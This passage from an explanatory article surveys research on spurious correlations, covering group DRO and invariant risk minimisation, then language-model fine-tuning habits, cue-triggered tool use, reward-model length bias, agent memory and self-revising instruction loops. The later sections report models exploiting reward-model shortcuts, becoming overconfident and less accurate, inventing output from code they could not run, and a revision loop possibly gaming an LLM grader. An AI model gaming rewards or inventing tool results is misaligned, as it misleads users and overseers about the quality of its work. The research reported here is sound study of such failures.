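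*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* found that large networks lose the benefit of grouping once they memorise the exceptions, because no group then has a high training loss. The same happens with weighted training. Adding a strong penalty on large weights or stopping training early raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

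A simpler method, group balancing, draws the same number of examples from each group. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on five image data sets, and group balancing had the higher worst-group accuracy on four.

### Looking for a rule that holds in every environment

*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, groups the examples by where they came from. These groups are called *environments*, and hospitals are a typical example. The method looks for features Φ(x) for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. A stronger form of this condition is that, for any two environments e and e′,

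P(Y | Φ(X), e) = P(Y | Φ(X), e′).

The practical version adds a penalty to the usual loss. It multiplies the model's output by a number w and measures how the loss R in each environment would respond to a small change in w:

penalty = Σ over e of ‖∇_w R_e(w · f)‖², at w = 1.

If more confident predictions would lower the loss in one hospital, or less confident ones in another, the penalty is positive.

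*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) tested this on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, then coloured each digit red or green to match its final label with a certain probability. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) uses the same design, with 30,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 for testing.

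| Environment | Accuracy of a rule that uses only colour | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 80% | 75% |
| Training 2 | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 10% | 75% |

Ordinary training favours colour because colour predicts the label correctly more often than the digit does, as the tag did in the biopsy example. But the best log-odds for colour are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first training environment and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single level of confidence in colour is right for both. For the digit, the best log-odds are log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both environments, so only the digit satisfies the condition.

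HyperAI's *Image Classification On Colored Mnist With*, a table of published results, lists a test accuracy of 17.1% for ordinary training and 66.9% for IRM. A network that sees only greyscale images can't use colour, and label noise limits it to 75% in every environment. IRM therefore came fairly close to that limit, but this result is hard to reproduce. An independent attempt, GitHub's *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, exceeded 60% at test after much tuning, and training was unstable across random seeds. When the penalty was too heavy, the network often gave every image the same output and stayed at 50%. A constant output satisfies the invariance condition perfectly because half the labels are positive in every environment.

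The gain is also smaller in other versions of the task. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained all three kinds of model on small samples.

| Training images | Ordinary training | IRM | Greyscale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

These labels must contain less noise than the original ones, or no model could exceed 75%.

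The wrong rule can also satisfy the penalty itself. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariant predictor even with infinitely many environments. For example, suppose the labels are +1 and −1, only 10% of them are flipped, and the loss is squared error. The best rule based on the digit alone predicts 0.8 or −0.8 and has an error of 0.36 in every environment. Another rule also follows the sign of the digit, but predicts a magnitude of 0.956 when the colour agrees with the digit and 0.294 when it doesn't. Apart from rounding, this rule's penalty is zero no matter how often colour matches the label, so adding environments that differ only in this respect can't rule it out. Its error averages 0.27 in the two training environments, so IRM selects it over the digit rule, but its error at test is 0.76. Its yes-or-no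 answers remain 90% correct because colour affects only its confidence.

### When are the groups insufficient?

If colour matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments, it would pass the invariance test as easily as the digit. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, no amount of data can identify the core feature by invariance if the cues relate to the label in the same way in every environment.

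*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) may offer a practical example. Each label in its version of coloured MNIST came in two colours. The researchers first grouped the data into four environments, each with one fixed colour per label, and then into two environments that contained all the colours, in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either grouping, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. If the two labels had no colours in common, as the description suggests, colour identified the label in every environment, and changing the ratios only changed how often each colour appeared.

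Environments can also differ and still be too few. Suppose a scan contains two cues, each equal to the label times some strength, plus noise. The strengths are 1 and 2 at one hospital, and 2 and 1 at another. Each cue is unstable, but their sum is three times the label plus noise at both hospitals, so a learner that adds them finds a feature that looks invariant. At a third hospital with strengths of 2 and 2, the sum would be four times the label plus noise, which would show that the feature is not invariant. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the main guarantee requires at least m + 1 environments when the cues vary in m independent directions. Fewer may be enough if the cues vary more simply.

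#### Two criteria for groups

Training data often comes without recorded environments, so researchers infer groups from the data instead. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two criteria that such groups must meet before a method like IRM can remove a spurious cue. The paper assumes that the cue and the core feature are independent among examples with the same label.

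The *falsity exposure* criterion requires that, for any feature h that depends only on the cues, if P(Y | h, g) is the same in every group g, then P(Y | h) equals P(Y). In other words, any feature made only of cues that is equally reliable in all groups must be useless for predicting Y.

The *label balance* criterion requires the ratio between any two labels to be the same in every group.

A common way to infer groups is to train a first model that relies on the cue, then separate the examples that fit its predictions from those that don't. On Colored MNIST this split meets both criteria. The split can fail the first criterion if there are two cues, such as an object's colour and the pattern behind it (an example from Chen and colleagues).

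In the biopsy case, the lesion matches the result for 75% of patients and the tag matches it for 90%. The first model follows the tag, so 900 of 1,000 patients go into the typical group and 100 into the other. If monitor wires match the result for 80% of patients, independently of the tag among patients with the same result, they match it for 720 of the 900 and 80 of the 100, which is 80% in both groups. The grouping therefore shows that the tag is spurious but makes the wires look like a core feature. Because the wires match the result more often than the lesion does, the best rule that passes the invariance test will follow the wires when they disagree with the lesion. That rule is 50% accurate at a hospital where wires are unrelated to the biopsy result.

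Grouping the same patients by tag fails the second criterion. Among those with the portable tag, 90% have a positive result, compared with 10% of the rest. A patient with a lesion then has a 96% chance of a positive result in the portable group and a 25% chance in the other. The lesion is as informative as before, but these probabilities differ because the groups have different proportions of positive results. A method that requires invariance would therefore reject the lesion, which is the feature it should find. Chen and colleagues prove that no predictor can satisfy both the invariance condition and independence from the cue if the labels are unbalanced in this way.

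They found a large imbalance in practice. When they split MultiNLI by a standard inference method, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Their own method divides the data so that the first model's predictions carry no information about the label within each group, then reweights the examples to balance the labels. If the first model is ideal, the method provably removes the cue. The first model in the biopsy example would not be ideal, because its predictions carry no information about the wires.

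### What happens when researchers choose the wrong attribute?

Researchers usually choose groups by noticing that a model does worse for some people than for others. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this led researchers to choose the wrong groups. A model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays was more accurate for one sex, but balancing the training data by sex did not help. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays, and that the model was using them as cues. Once researchers balanced the test data for these, the difference in accuracy disappeared.

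Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four data sets. In each, a cue matched the label in 87.5% of the training examples but was unrelated to the label at test. A second attribute divided the training examples in half, and the cue matched the label in 95% of one half and 80% of the other.

| Data | Label | Cue | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | odd or even | black or white background | red or green digit |
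| CheXpert X-rays | fluid around the lungs | pacemaker | sex |
| CelebA portraits | blond hair | perceived gender | smiling |
| Civil Comments | toxic comment | mention of gender | mention of religion |

They trained 306 models with four methods and up to 15 groupings, using three random seeds each. With ordinary training, AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.25 when the cue stopped predicting the label. The next table gives accuracy on the worse half of the data, averaged over group DRO and resampling, which balances the groups in each batch.

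| Groups based on | Lowest accuracy by second attribute | Distance from test data |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 0.527 |
| Cue and label | 77.9% | 0.113 |
| Cue, label and second attribute | 79.2% | 0 |
| Whether cue and label match | 77.2% | 0.113 |
| Cue alone | 69.6% | 0.527 |
| Label alone | 69.6% | 0.527 |
| Second attribute alone | 69.4% | 0.527 |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 0.527 |
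| Random groups | 69.3% | 0.527 |

The groupings that separated typical examples from exceptions helped. Groups based on the second attribute did not reduce the disparity between its two halves, which is usually the reason for choosing them. The best groupings raised AUC by more than 0.07 over ordinary training, while the worst lowered it by up to 0.08. In the table's averages, the good groupings clearly helped, but the bad ones lost only about a point, which is less than the variation between seeds. The evidence that bad groups do harm comes mainly from the individual experiments, where grouping by the second attribute alone lowered AUC in 10 of 16.

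The last column contains the proposed explanation. Alloula and colleagues divide the data into the eight combinations of label, cue and second attribute, which are equally common at test. For each grouping, they calculate how close the training data can come to this even mixture if one may change only the weights of whole groups. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and their figures correspond to

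Σ ⅛ log(⅛ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of combination i after reweighting. (Their notation puts the two distributions in the opposite order, which would give other numbers.)

Sex, for instance, already divides the X-rays in half, so giving both halves equal weight leaves the distance at 0.527. Grouping by cue and label can break the link between them, which lowers the distance to 0.113. Some distance remains because 80% of the exceptions, but only 46% of the typical examples, come from the half with the weaker correlation. Adding the second attribute to the groups removes that imbalance too.

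Across the data sets, the correlation between this distance and performance was between 0.73 and 0.97 in magnitude. But most groupings have a distance close to either 0.113 or 0.527, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between groupings that isolate the exceptions and groupings that don't. The distance also can't explain why random groups did worse than no groups, since it is 0.527 for both. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the methods themselves lower performance somewhat, and that only a useful grouping makes up for the loss. Calculating the distance also requires knowing what will change at test, which people outside an experiment seldom know.

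The best grouping also depends on the method. Group DRO and resampling reweight examples, and grouping by the cue alone did not help them. Of the other two methods, one trains a separate output layer for each group, and the other tries to remove information about the group from the network's features. Both work best when every group contains both labels, so their best results generally came from grouping by the cue alone.

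#### Are finer groups always better?

Alloula and colleagues found little risk in dividing the data by every attribute when nobody knows which one matters. Randomly splitting each cue-and-label group in two made no significant difference, and neither did using more specific groups in Civil Comments, such as mentions of men instead of mentions of any gender. The researchers suggest that finer groups are unlikely to do harm and may help someone who is unsure of the cause.

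This is probably true for eight groups of reasonable size, but there is some evidence that it may not hold for more. Joshi and colleagues measured the difference between average and worst-group accuracy after applying methods meant to reduce it. Averaged over the methods, the difference was at most 5 points on data sets with four groups, nearly 10 with eight groups, and 18 with sixteen. They point out that the data sets also differ in other ways, so the number of groups may not be the only cause. In the data set with sixteen groups, 98.5% of each class had the usual cue, and three small groups made up 0.5% each. Group DRO gave these small groups very different weights even though they were the same size, which suggests that it was overfitting to some of them.

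Small groups also make it hard to identify the worst group, just as searching through small cells turns up large effects by luck. For example, a model might misclassify 10% of waterbirds on land. If we randomly divide 60 new photographs of these birds into ten groups of six, there is a 70% chance that at least one group has an error rate of a third or more. Like splitting a cell, using finer groups helps if it separates examples in which the cue relates differently to the label and leaves enough examples in each group.

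### Can removing the cue be too hard even with good groups?

Even if the environments contain enough information to identify the core feature, finding it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct data from two or more environments, with one hidden direction that predicts the label in the same way in all of them. They prove that an exhaustive search would find this direction from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but that under their assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can find it, even approximately.

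The theorem assumes that it is hard for a learner to find which combination of a few input coordinates, among many, the label depends on. Zhou and colleagues motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, which asks for a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can find such a group if it is small enough. However, Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their assumption follows from this belief, so the theorem depends on a separate hypothesis.

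The difficulty in their construction comes mainly from finding the core feature among the non-cue coordinates, which would be just as hard without the cue. The cue occupies a single extra coordinate, and a learner could spot it by checking which coordinate's correlation with the label changes between environments. The theorem shows that good environments don't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that cues make fast learning impossible in ordinary images or text.

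Their results on the amount of data needed are more directly about cues. In the linear model, suppose the core feature has k dimensions out of d, and let γ measure how much the cues' behaviour differs between environments. The number of examples needed from each of E environments is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E γ²).

Below about half this threshold, no method can reliably recover the core feature. Halving the difference between environments quadruples the data needed, so two very different hospitals can help more than several similar ones. The formula applies only if the environments together vary every cue direction.

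The researchers simulated data with 20 features, four of them core. Exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. It had to compare only 4,845 sets of four features, but with 200 features, 40 of them core, it would have to compare about 10⁴² sets. When γ was 0.1, the method they tested picked 20% of the core features, no better than choosing four features at random. When γ was 0.6, it picked all of them.

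The tests on real images are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO was 79% in the setting labeled low-diversity and 87% in the one labeled high-diversity. But the high-diversity setting also had a much weaker correlation between bird and background, and ordinary training improved even more, from 68% to 84%. On Colored MNIST, IRM had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, 61% compared with 54%, even when the environments did not differ, so invariance across environments can't explain that gain.

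Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which fast methods work. One is that the cues' correlations with the label vary visibly between environments while the core features' correlations stay stable. They recommend checking this first by calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every environment. If none of the correlations vary much, collecting data from a different kind of place is likely to help more than collecting further examples from the same places.

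### Can an algorithm find the groups by itself?

Labelling the cue in every training example is expensive, and it is impossible if nobody has noticed the cue. Many methods therefore infer the groups, usually by assuming that a network learns the cue first. If so, the examples that a partly trained network gets wrong are probably those where the cue points to the wrong label.

In the pooled Colored MNIST training data, the digit matches the label 75% of the time and the colour matches it 85% of the time. The same data could come from a source in which colour is the stable feature and the digit is the spurious cue. No method that uses only the pooled images and labels can tell these two cases apart, so it needs an outside assumption, such as that spurious cues are easier to learn.

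Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption holds less well. They took photographs of four kinds of scene and added objects as cues. In one version, sports scenes usually contained a golf ball. In the other, the ball could be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, which takes a network longer to learn. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Groups | Cue learned quickly | Cue learned slowly |
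|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | inferred | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | inferred | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | inferred | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | known | 64.4% | 69.9% |

With the slower cue, the network was already using the scene itself when the methods inferred their groups, so the methods grouped more of the exceptions with the typical examples. Two of the three methods got worse, and all three fell behind group balancing with the true groups.

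In *Fine-Grained Bias Exploration and Mitigation for Group-Robust Classification*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2025) try to train a network that relies more completely on the cue. They train a first network on a random tenth of the data, then select the half of each class about which it is most confident. These are mostly typical examples, so a second network trained on them sees few exceptions that would correct its reliance on the cue. They use the second network's predictions as labels for the cue and weight the examples so that every class has the same mixture of inferred cues. In the scanner data, each exception would count nine times as much as a typical scan. The method assumes one cue per class, though that cue may combine several features. If the network mostly learned the stronger feature, as in the example with the tag and the wires, weighting by the inferred groups could leave the other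 feature correlated with the class.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses several networks that other researchers trained for other purposes. It uses each one to divide every class into typical examples and outliers, which lie closer to the centre of another class than to their own. The method then takes the network it is trying to correct and suppresses the features that distinguish the two sets. It treats outliers that move back to their own class as likely exceptions, and trains a new last layer on equal numbers of these exceptions and typical examples.

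On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 89.1%, about the same as the reported 88.9% for group DRO with known groups. It fell to 75.3% when random divisions replaced the other networks' proposals, so the proposals contained useful information. On chest X-rays, the method reached 71.4%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary training and 74.5% for group DRO.

#### Who chooses the settings?

A method that infers its groups may still need known groups to choose its settings, such as how much extra weight to give the exceptions. Settings chosen using a held-out set from the same source as the training data, without group labels, can make the model rely on the cue, as they would in the biopsy example.

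Joshi and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for each method and kept those with the best worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. Badly chosen settings, even from carefully selected ranges, could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points. Li and colleagues list JTT in their comparison as using group labels for validation but not for training. Alloula and colleagues found that JTT's success also depended on which groups they used to select the model.

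Zhao and colleagues aim to avoid group labels in both training and validation. Li and colleagues also use none, and they keep the network from the last round of training instead of selecting the best one. They fix the strengths of two adjustments at 10 and 0.1 without explaining in the main text how they chose these values.

Their 93.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may also be partly due to the validation images, which they use to infer the groups and retrain the last layer. In these images, the background carries no information about the bird. The people who built the data set had to know the cue to arrange the images that way. A new last layer could learn from such images to ignore the background even if the inferred groups were wrong.

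## Do language models and self-revising agents fail in the same way?

Large language models learn from an enormous amount of text, and developers then *fine-tune* them by training them further on examples of how they should respond. These examples usually come from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, so the model can learn to treat a quirk of one collection as a cue for that behaviour. Most of these failures resemble reliance on the scanner tag, because the model does well on new prompts from the same collections but goes wrong where the cue no longer fits. Agents that revise their own instructions or memories can fail in this way too, but they are also exposed to narrow overfitting because they choose among many revisions using a few test questions.

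### Habits from one part of the training data

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several odd behaviours of Tülu 3, a language model whose developers have released all its fine-tuning data. For example, the model often ends its solutions to maths problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples contain this phrase, and it appears in 93% of the responses to problems with two numbered parts.

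To check that the data caused the habit, the researchers trained new models on different mixtures. A model that never saw the phrase in fine-tuning never used it. The phrase became less common when they added two-part problems without it, and more common when they added more problems that included it. The model seems to learn roughly how often the phrase follows this layout, as a learner with two cells learns what share of patients in each cell need treatment. A test drawn from the same source would count the habit as correct, since the held-out responses end with the phrase just as often.

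This habit is harmless, but others are not. In about 250 training examples, the question credits someone with an invention that wasn't theirs, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the right response is to reject the premise. Tülu 3 learned to do this, but it also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The observation is sufficient, because the question contains everything needed to tell whether the premise is true. But none of these examples names the real inventor, just as Hans's lessons included no questions that his teacher couldn't answer.

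Either removing some of the false examples or adding true ones made the model reject fewer true facts, while it still rejected over 90% of false ones. These examples came from a much larger collection of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back, and removing the whole collection also reduced wrong rejections. The model therefore rejected true facts partly because of a general tendency to contradict the user.

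Some cues lower accuracy on standard tests. In one maths collection, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths collections. In the same collection, 65% of the responses use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their content, the model used the library 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

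They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a data-extraction task, which in the training data usually calls for a one-word answer. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which was trained on different data, was barely affected. This suggests that the new wording did not simply make the questions harder.

All these results fit a shift gap. The cause is less certain for commercial models, because their training data are not public. In 20 trials of each wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". A training cue could explain this, but without the data nobody can tell what the cue is, or whether the failure comes from fine-tuning at all.

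Later training does not reliably remove such habits. Tülu 3 went through two more stages after the initial fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning on maths, and the habits became stronger in some cases and weaker in others. They also appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Training a model on its own responses doesn't seem to help either. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, most of which use its own outputs as labels. Some of their models had been trained on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance correlated with particular ratings, and the test data reversed that correlation. The methods had almost no systematic effect on how much these models relied on the cue. If a model's own labels follow the cue, training on them provides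 no signal against using it.

### When a cue triggers a tool

A cue can also affect what a model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web and run Python code. The training data contained 500 factual questions, where searching is useful, and 500 maths problems, where code is useful.

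In each experiment, the researchers added a cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The cue was a made-up web-index label, the word "reference" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. None of these makes a search more useful. After training, the researchers tested the model on the same maths problems with and without the cue. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level problems.

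| Cue | Search rate on DeepMath: without cue, with cue | Search rate on GSM8K: without cue, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7%, 23.4% | 0.0%, 9.5% |
| Web-index label | 2.7%, 22.6% | 0.9%, 40.1% |
| "Reference" | 1.8%, 9.5% | 1.2%, 21.3% |

Adding the cue changed the search rate by less than two points before training, or after training on data without the cue. Training lasted for 30 steps of 64 questions, slightly less than two passes through the data, so the model had little opportunity to memorise individual questions. This is a shift gap in the choice of tool. Testing on new factual questions with the cue would not reveal it, because searching is appropriate for those questions.

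The researchers then varied how often the answer-tag instruction appeared with factual questions as opposed to maths problems.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
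| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The effect was strong at 80% and above and largely absent at 70% and below. But each row comes from a single training run with one cue, so the threshold may differ for other cues or even for another run.

The opposite experiment, with code-like cues on the maths problems, led to hardly any unnecessary Python use on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model associates a cue with a tool only if it is learning to use that tool well. During training, validation accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. The cue's meaning also seems to matter, since code-like cues on the factual questions raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. But the comparison involves only one task that improved and one that did not, so some other difference between the tasks could explain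 the result.

#### Why a reward for correct answers leaves the habit in place

Suppose the model searches with probability π, and its chance of a correct answer is u₁ if it searches and u₀ if it does not. Its expected reward is then

πu₁ + (1 − π)u₀.

If a search neither helps nor harms, u₁ equals u₀ and the reward is the same for every π, so it doesn't favor a lower search rate. The model searched on 40% of GSM8K problems with the web-index label and 1% without it, but its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it.

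In the main experiment, the cue appeared in the training data only on factual questions, where searching usually helps, and never on maths problems. Even a harmful search would therefore have gone unpunished. The model had no exceptions to learn from, just as the maze agent with a settled route never encountered any.

During training, the model attempts each question eight times, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the average. If all eight answers are right, each attempt scores 1 and nothing changes, even if half of them included a pointless search. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract 0.5 for every tool call that another language model judges unnecessary. If four of the attempts each include one such search, they score 0.5 while the other four score 1. The average is then 0.75, so training favours the other four.

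With this penalty, the search rate on maths problems was at most 0.3%, whether or not the cue was present. Accuracy on GSM8K problems with the cue was about 92%, compared with 82% to 86% for models trained without the penalty.

How the penalty achieved this is less clear, because the training data still contained no maths problems with the cue. It may have discouraged searches on factual questions that the judge classed as answerable from memory by a competent model, which would have weakened the link between the cue and searching. The reported results with the penalty cover only maths problems, so we can't tell whether the model also stopped making searches it needed.

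### How reward models come to favour surface features

Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no answer key. Developers then often train a *reward model*, which learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. In the usual formula, if two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Suppose people choose the longer response 70% of the time, mostly because it covers more. A reward model that uses only length would learn to give the longer response an extra log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. It would correctly predict about 70% of new comparisons from the same source.

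The trouble comes when developers optimise a language model for this score. The usual method also discourages it from moving too far from the model it started as, with a strength β. At the optimum, the probability of a response y is proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(r(y)/β).

If the longer of two equally good responses scores an extra 0.85 points, optimisation with β = 0.5 multiplies its probability relative to the shorter one by 5.4. With β = 0.1, the factor is nearly 5,000. A mild preference in the data can therefore become a strong tendency in the optimised model, which will produce longer responses that don't cover more.

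If raters choose longer responses because they cover more, length is like the scanner tag, and a reward model that measured coverage well could predict their choices without it. If raters simply like long responses, length is one of the causes of the label, as when doctors let the tag influence their diagnosis. We can't tell which is true from the comparisons alone.

#### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

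An obvious remedy is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using a language model with 3 billion parameters. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and trained four models for each of three values of λ.

| | No length penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
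| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC for telling right answers from wrong by confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses but also made the model more confident and less accurate, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the decline.

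Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, because removing one shortcut redirects optimisation towards another. A plausible mechanism is that expressions of doubt make responses longer. At λ = 8, a ten-token caveat lowers the score by 0.8 points. Reward models also tend to give higher scores to responses that sound confident, so dropping the caveat raises the score for both reasons.

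The experiment clearly shows that the penalty had side effects but doesn't fully explain them. Stated confidence rose by only four points, while accuracy fell by fifteen. Shorter responses may have directly caused some of the drop in accuracy, for example by giving the model fewer words in which to work out an answer. The drop is also not an estimation gap or a shift gap as defined earlier, because it is the difference in accuracy between two differently trained models on the same test.

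The problem is hard to notice because developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of responses, but the language model trained with it then produces different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another shortcut or removes useful information. This holds even if developers know the true quality of every response in the collection. The proof uses one reward model and one collection with four different starting models. Every score on the collection is the same in all four cases, but the outcomes after training differ.

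They also re-examined a published method for correcting length bias. Across all responses to a standard set of prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The near-zero overall correlation hid this, as the combined recovery rate hid the drug's effect on men and women.

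The researchers propose training a language model with the corrected reward, or at least selecting its highest-scoring responses, and then measuring other features as well as the penalised one. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had not strengthened another shortcut. The proposed check can still miss features that nobody measures.

Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses can also make a fault more common without any further training. Africa and Mani prove that this happens if higher-scoring responses are more likely to have the fault. If a fifth of a model's responses are overconfident and these always score highest, the highest-scoring of three will be overconfident 49% of the time.

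### Correlations stored in an agent's memory

Some agents keep written records of past tasks and retrieve the ones that resemble the current task. This lets them learn without changing the underlying model, but a misleading association can enter the memory and stay there. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests this with household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping.

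The paper distinguishes three sources of misleading associations. The first is a common cause that appears in the records. For example, a task that involves heating food brings up memories that mention a microwave and also requires the agent to go to the microwave, so the agent may then go there whenever a retrieved memory mentions one. The second is a common cause that nobody recorded, such as a user's unstated preference. The third is selection, which occurs if the agent stores only some of its experiences, like the archivist who discarded some of the scans.

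The table gives results for one of the three language models tested, on household tasks. The last three columns show how often the agent's reasoning followed a misleading association.

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
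| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system improved accuracy on ordinary tasks and made the agent more likely to follow misleading associations. According to the paper, this is because the systems retrieve whatever resembles the current task, so one that is good at finding useful entries is also good at finding misleading ones. But some of the increase comes from the choice of baseline, since an agent without a memory has no stored entries to mislead it.

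These failures are closer to a shift gap than to narrow overfitting because the test tasks break the stored associations. We can't calculate the gap from the table, since accuracy and the rate of misled reasoning are different measures.

Memory also prolongs the harm from a mistake. After the agent retrieved one misleading entry, its later decisions became less accurate, though accuracy sometimes partly recovered. The agent may also store a record of what it did and then treat that record as evidence for doing it again. The paper proposes a correction that removes what entries from the same context have in common before storing them. At retrieval, it gives less weight to entries whose relevance depends on such shared features. The correction reduced reliance on all three kinds of association without lowering performance on ordinary tasks.

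### How an agent revises its own instructions

An agent can also change the instructions that it follows. Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, describes a loop that does this for a model answering questions about long chat histories. Each run uses 50 questions to develop revisions and another 100 to check them, all from a benchmark of 500. The loop works as follows:

1. The model answers the 50 development questions.
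2. A program sorts its mistakes by cause. For example, the relevant passage may be missing, or the model may have seen it and still answered wrongly.
3. The loop selects the most common cause that it is able to address.
4. A language model writes a revision, usually an addition to the instructions.
5. The loop checks that the revision is valid and runs without errors.
6. The model answers the development questions again. The loop rejects the revision unless it reduces the targeted mistakes without lowering overall accuracy.
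7. The model answers the 100 held-out questions with and without the revision. The loop keeps the revision if accuracy on these questions does not fall.

It then looks for another revision, and moves to the next cause of mistakes when it accepts one or runs out of attempts.

In an earlier run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the development questions but by only 4 on the held-out ones. The gap is evidence of narrow overfitting, because both sets came from the same benchmark. Some revisions contained details of particular questions, such as how to count weddings, that did not help with new questions.

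The main experiment repeated the process with five random divisions of the benchmark. Held-out accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points in four runs and by 1 point in the fifth. In total, 43 answers changed from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong. The runs share some questions, so these totals are weaker evidence than they would be from five separate benchmarks.

Nakajima credits the held-out check with keeping out overfitted revisions, but it rejected only two of the 44 proposed. Of the rest, one failed the validity check, 27 failed on the development questions, and the loop accepted 14.

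The scoring may also have allowed a shortcut. All the successful revisions included instructions to trust the text the model had found and not to hedge. Another language model scored the answers, and if it scored direct answers higher, some of the improvement may come only from a change in tone.

#### Accepting revisions that do nothing

In the run that gained only 1 point, the model was already right on 44 of the 50 development questions. The loop still accepted six revisions, five of them to the instructions. These five changed held-out accuracy by +1, +7, +9, 0 and +1 points. The last two changes were indistinguishable from noise, since one revision fixed five answers and broke five, and the other fixed seven and broke six.

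The loop accepted them because it required only that accuracy not fall. If a useless revision changes 12 of the 100 answers, and each change is equally likely to correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, the revision has a 61% chance of passing. Requiring a gain of at least 2 points, as suggested in the software's notes, would lower this to 39%. Requiring 8 points would lower it to 2%, but would also reject many revisions with a small real benefit. A larger held-out set would make it easier to distinguish those revisions from useless ones.

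Nakajima considers the gains of 7 and 9 points real and suggests the loop should have stopped after them. But the paper also reports that accuracy before each revision stayed near 79%. If the third revision had really added 9 points, the fourth comparison should have started at about 88%. Much of that gain may also have been noise.

### How repeated selection wears out a held-out set

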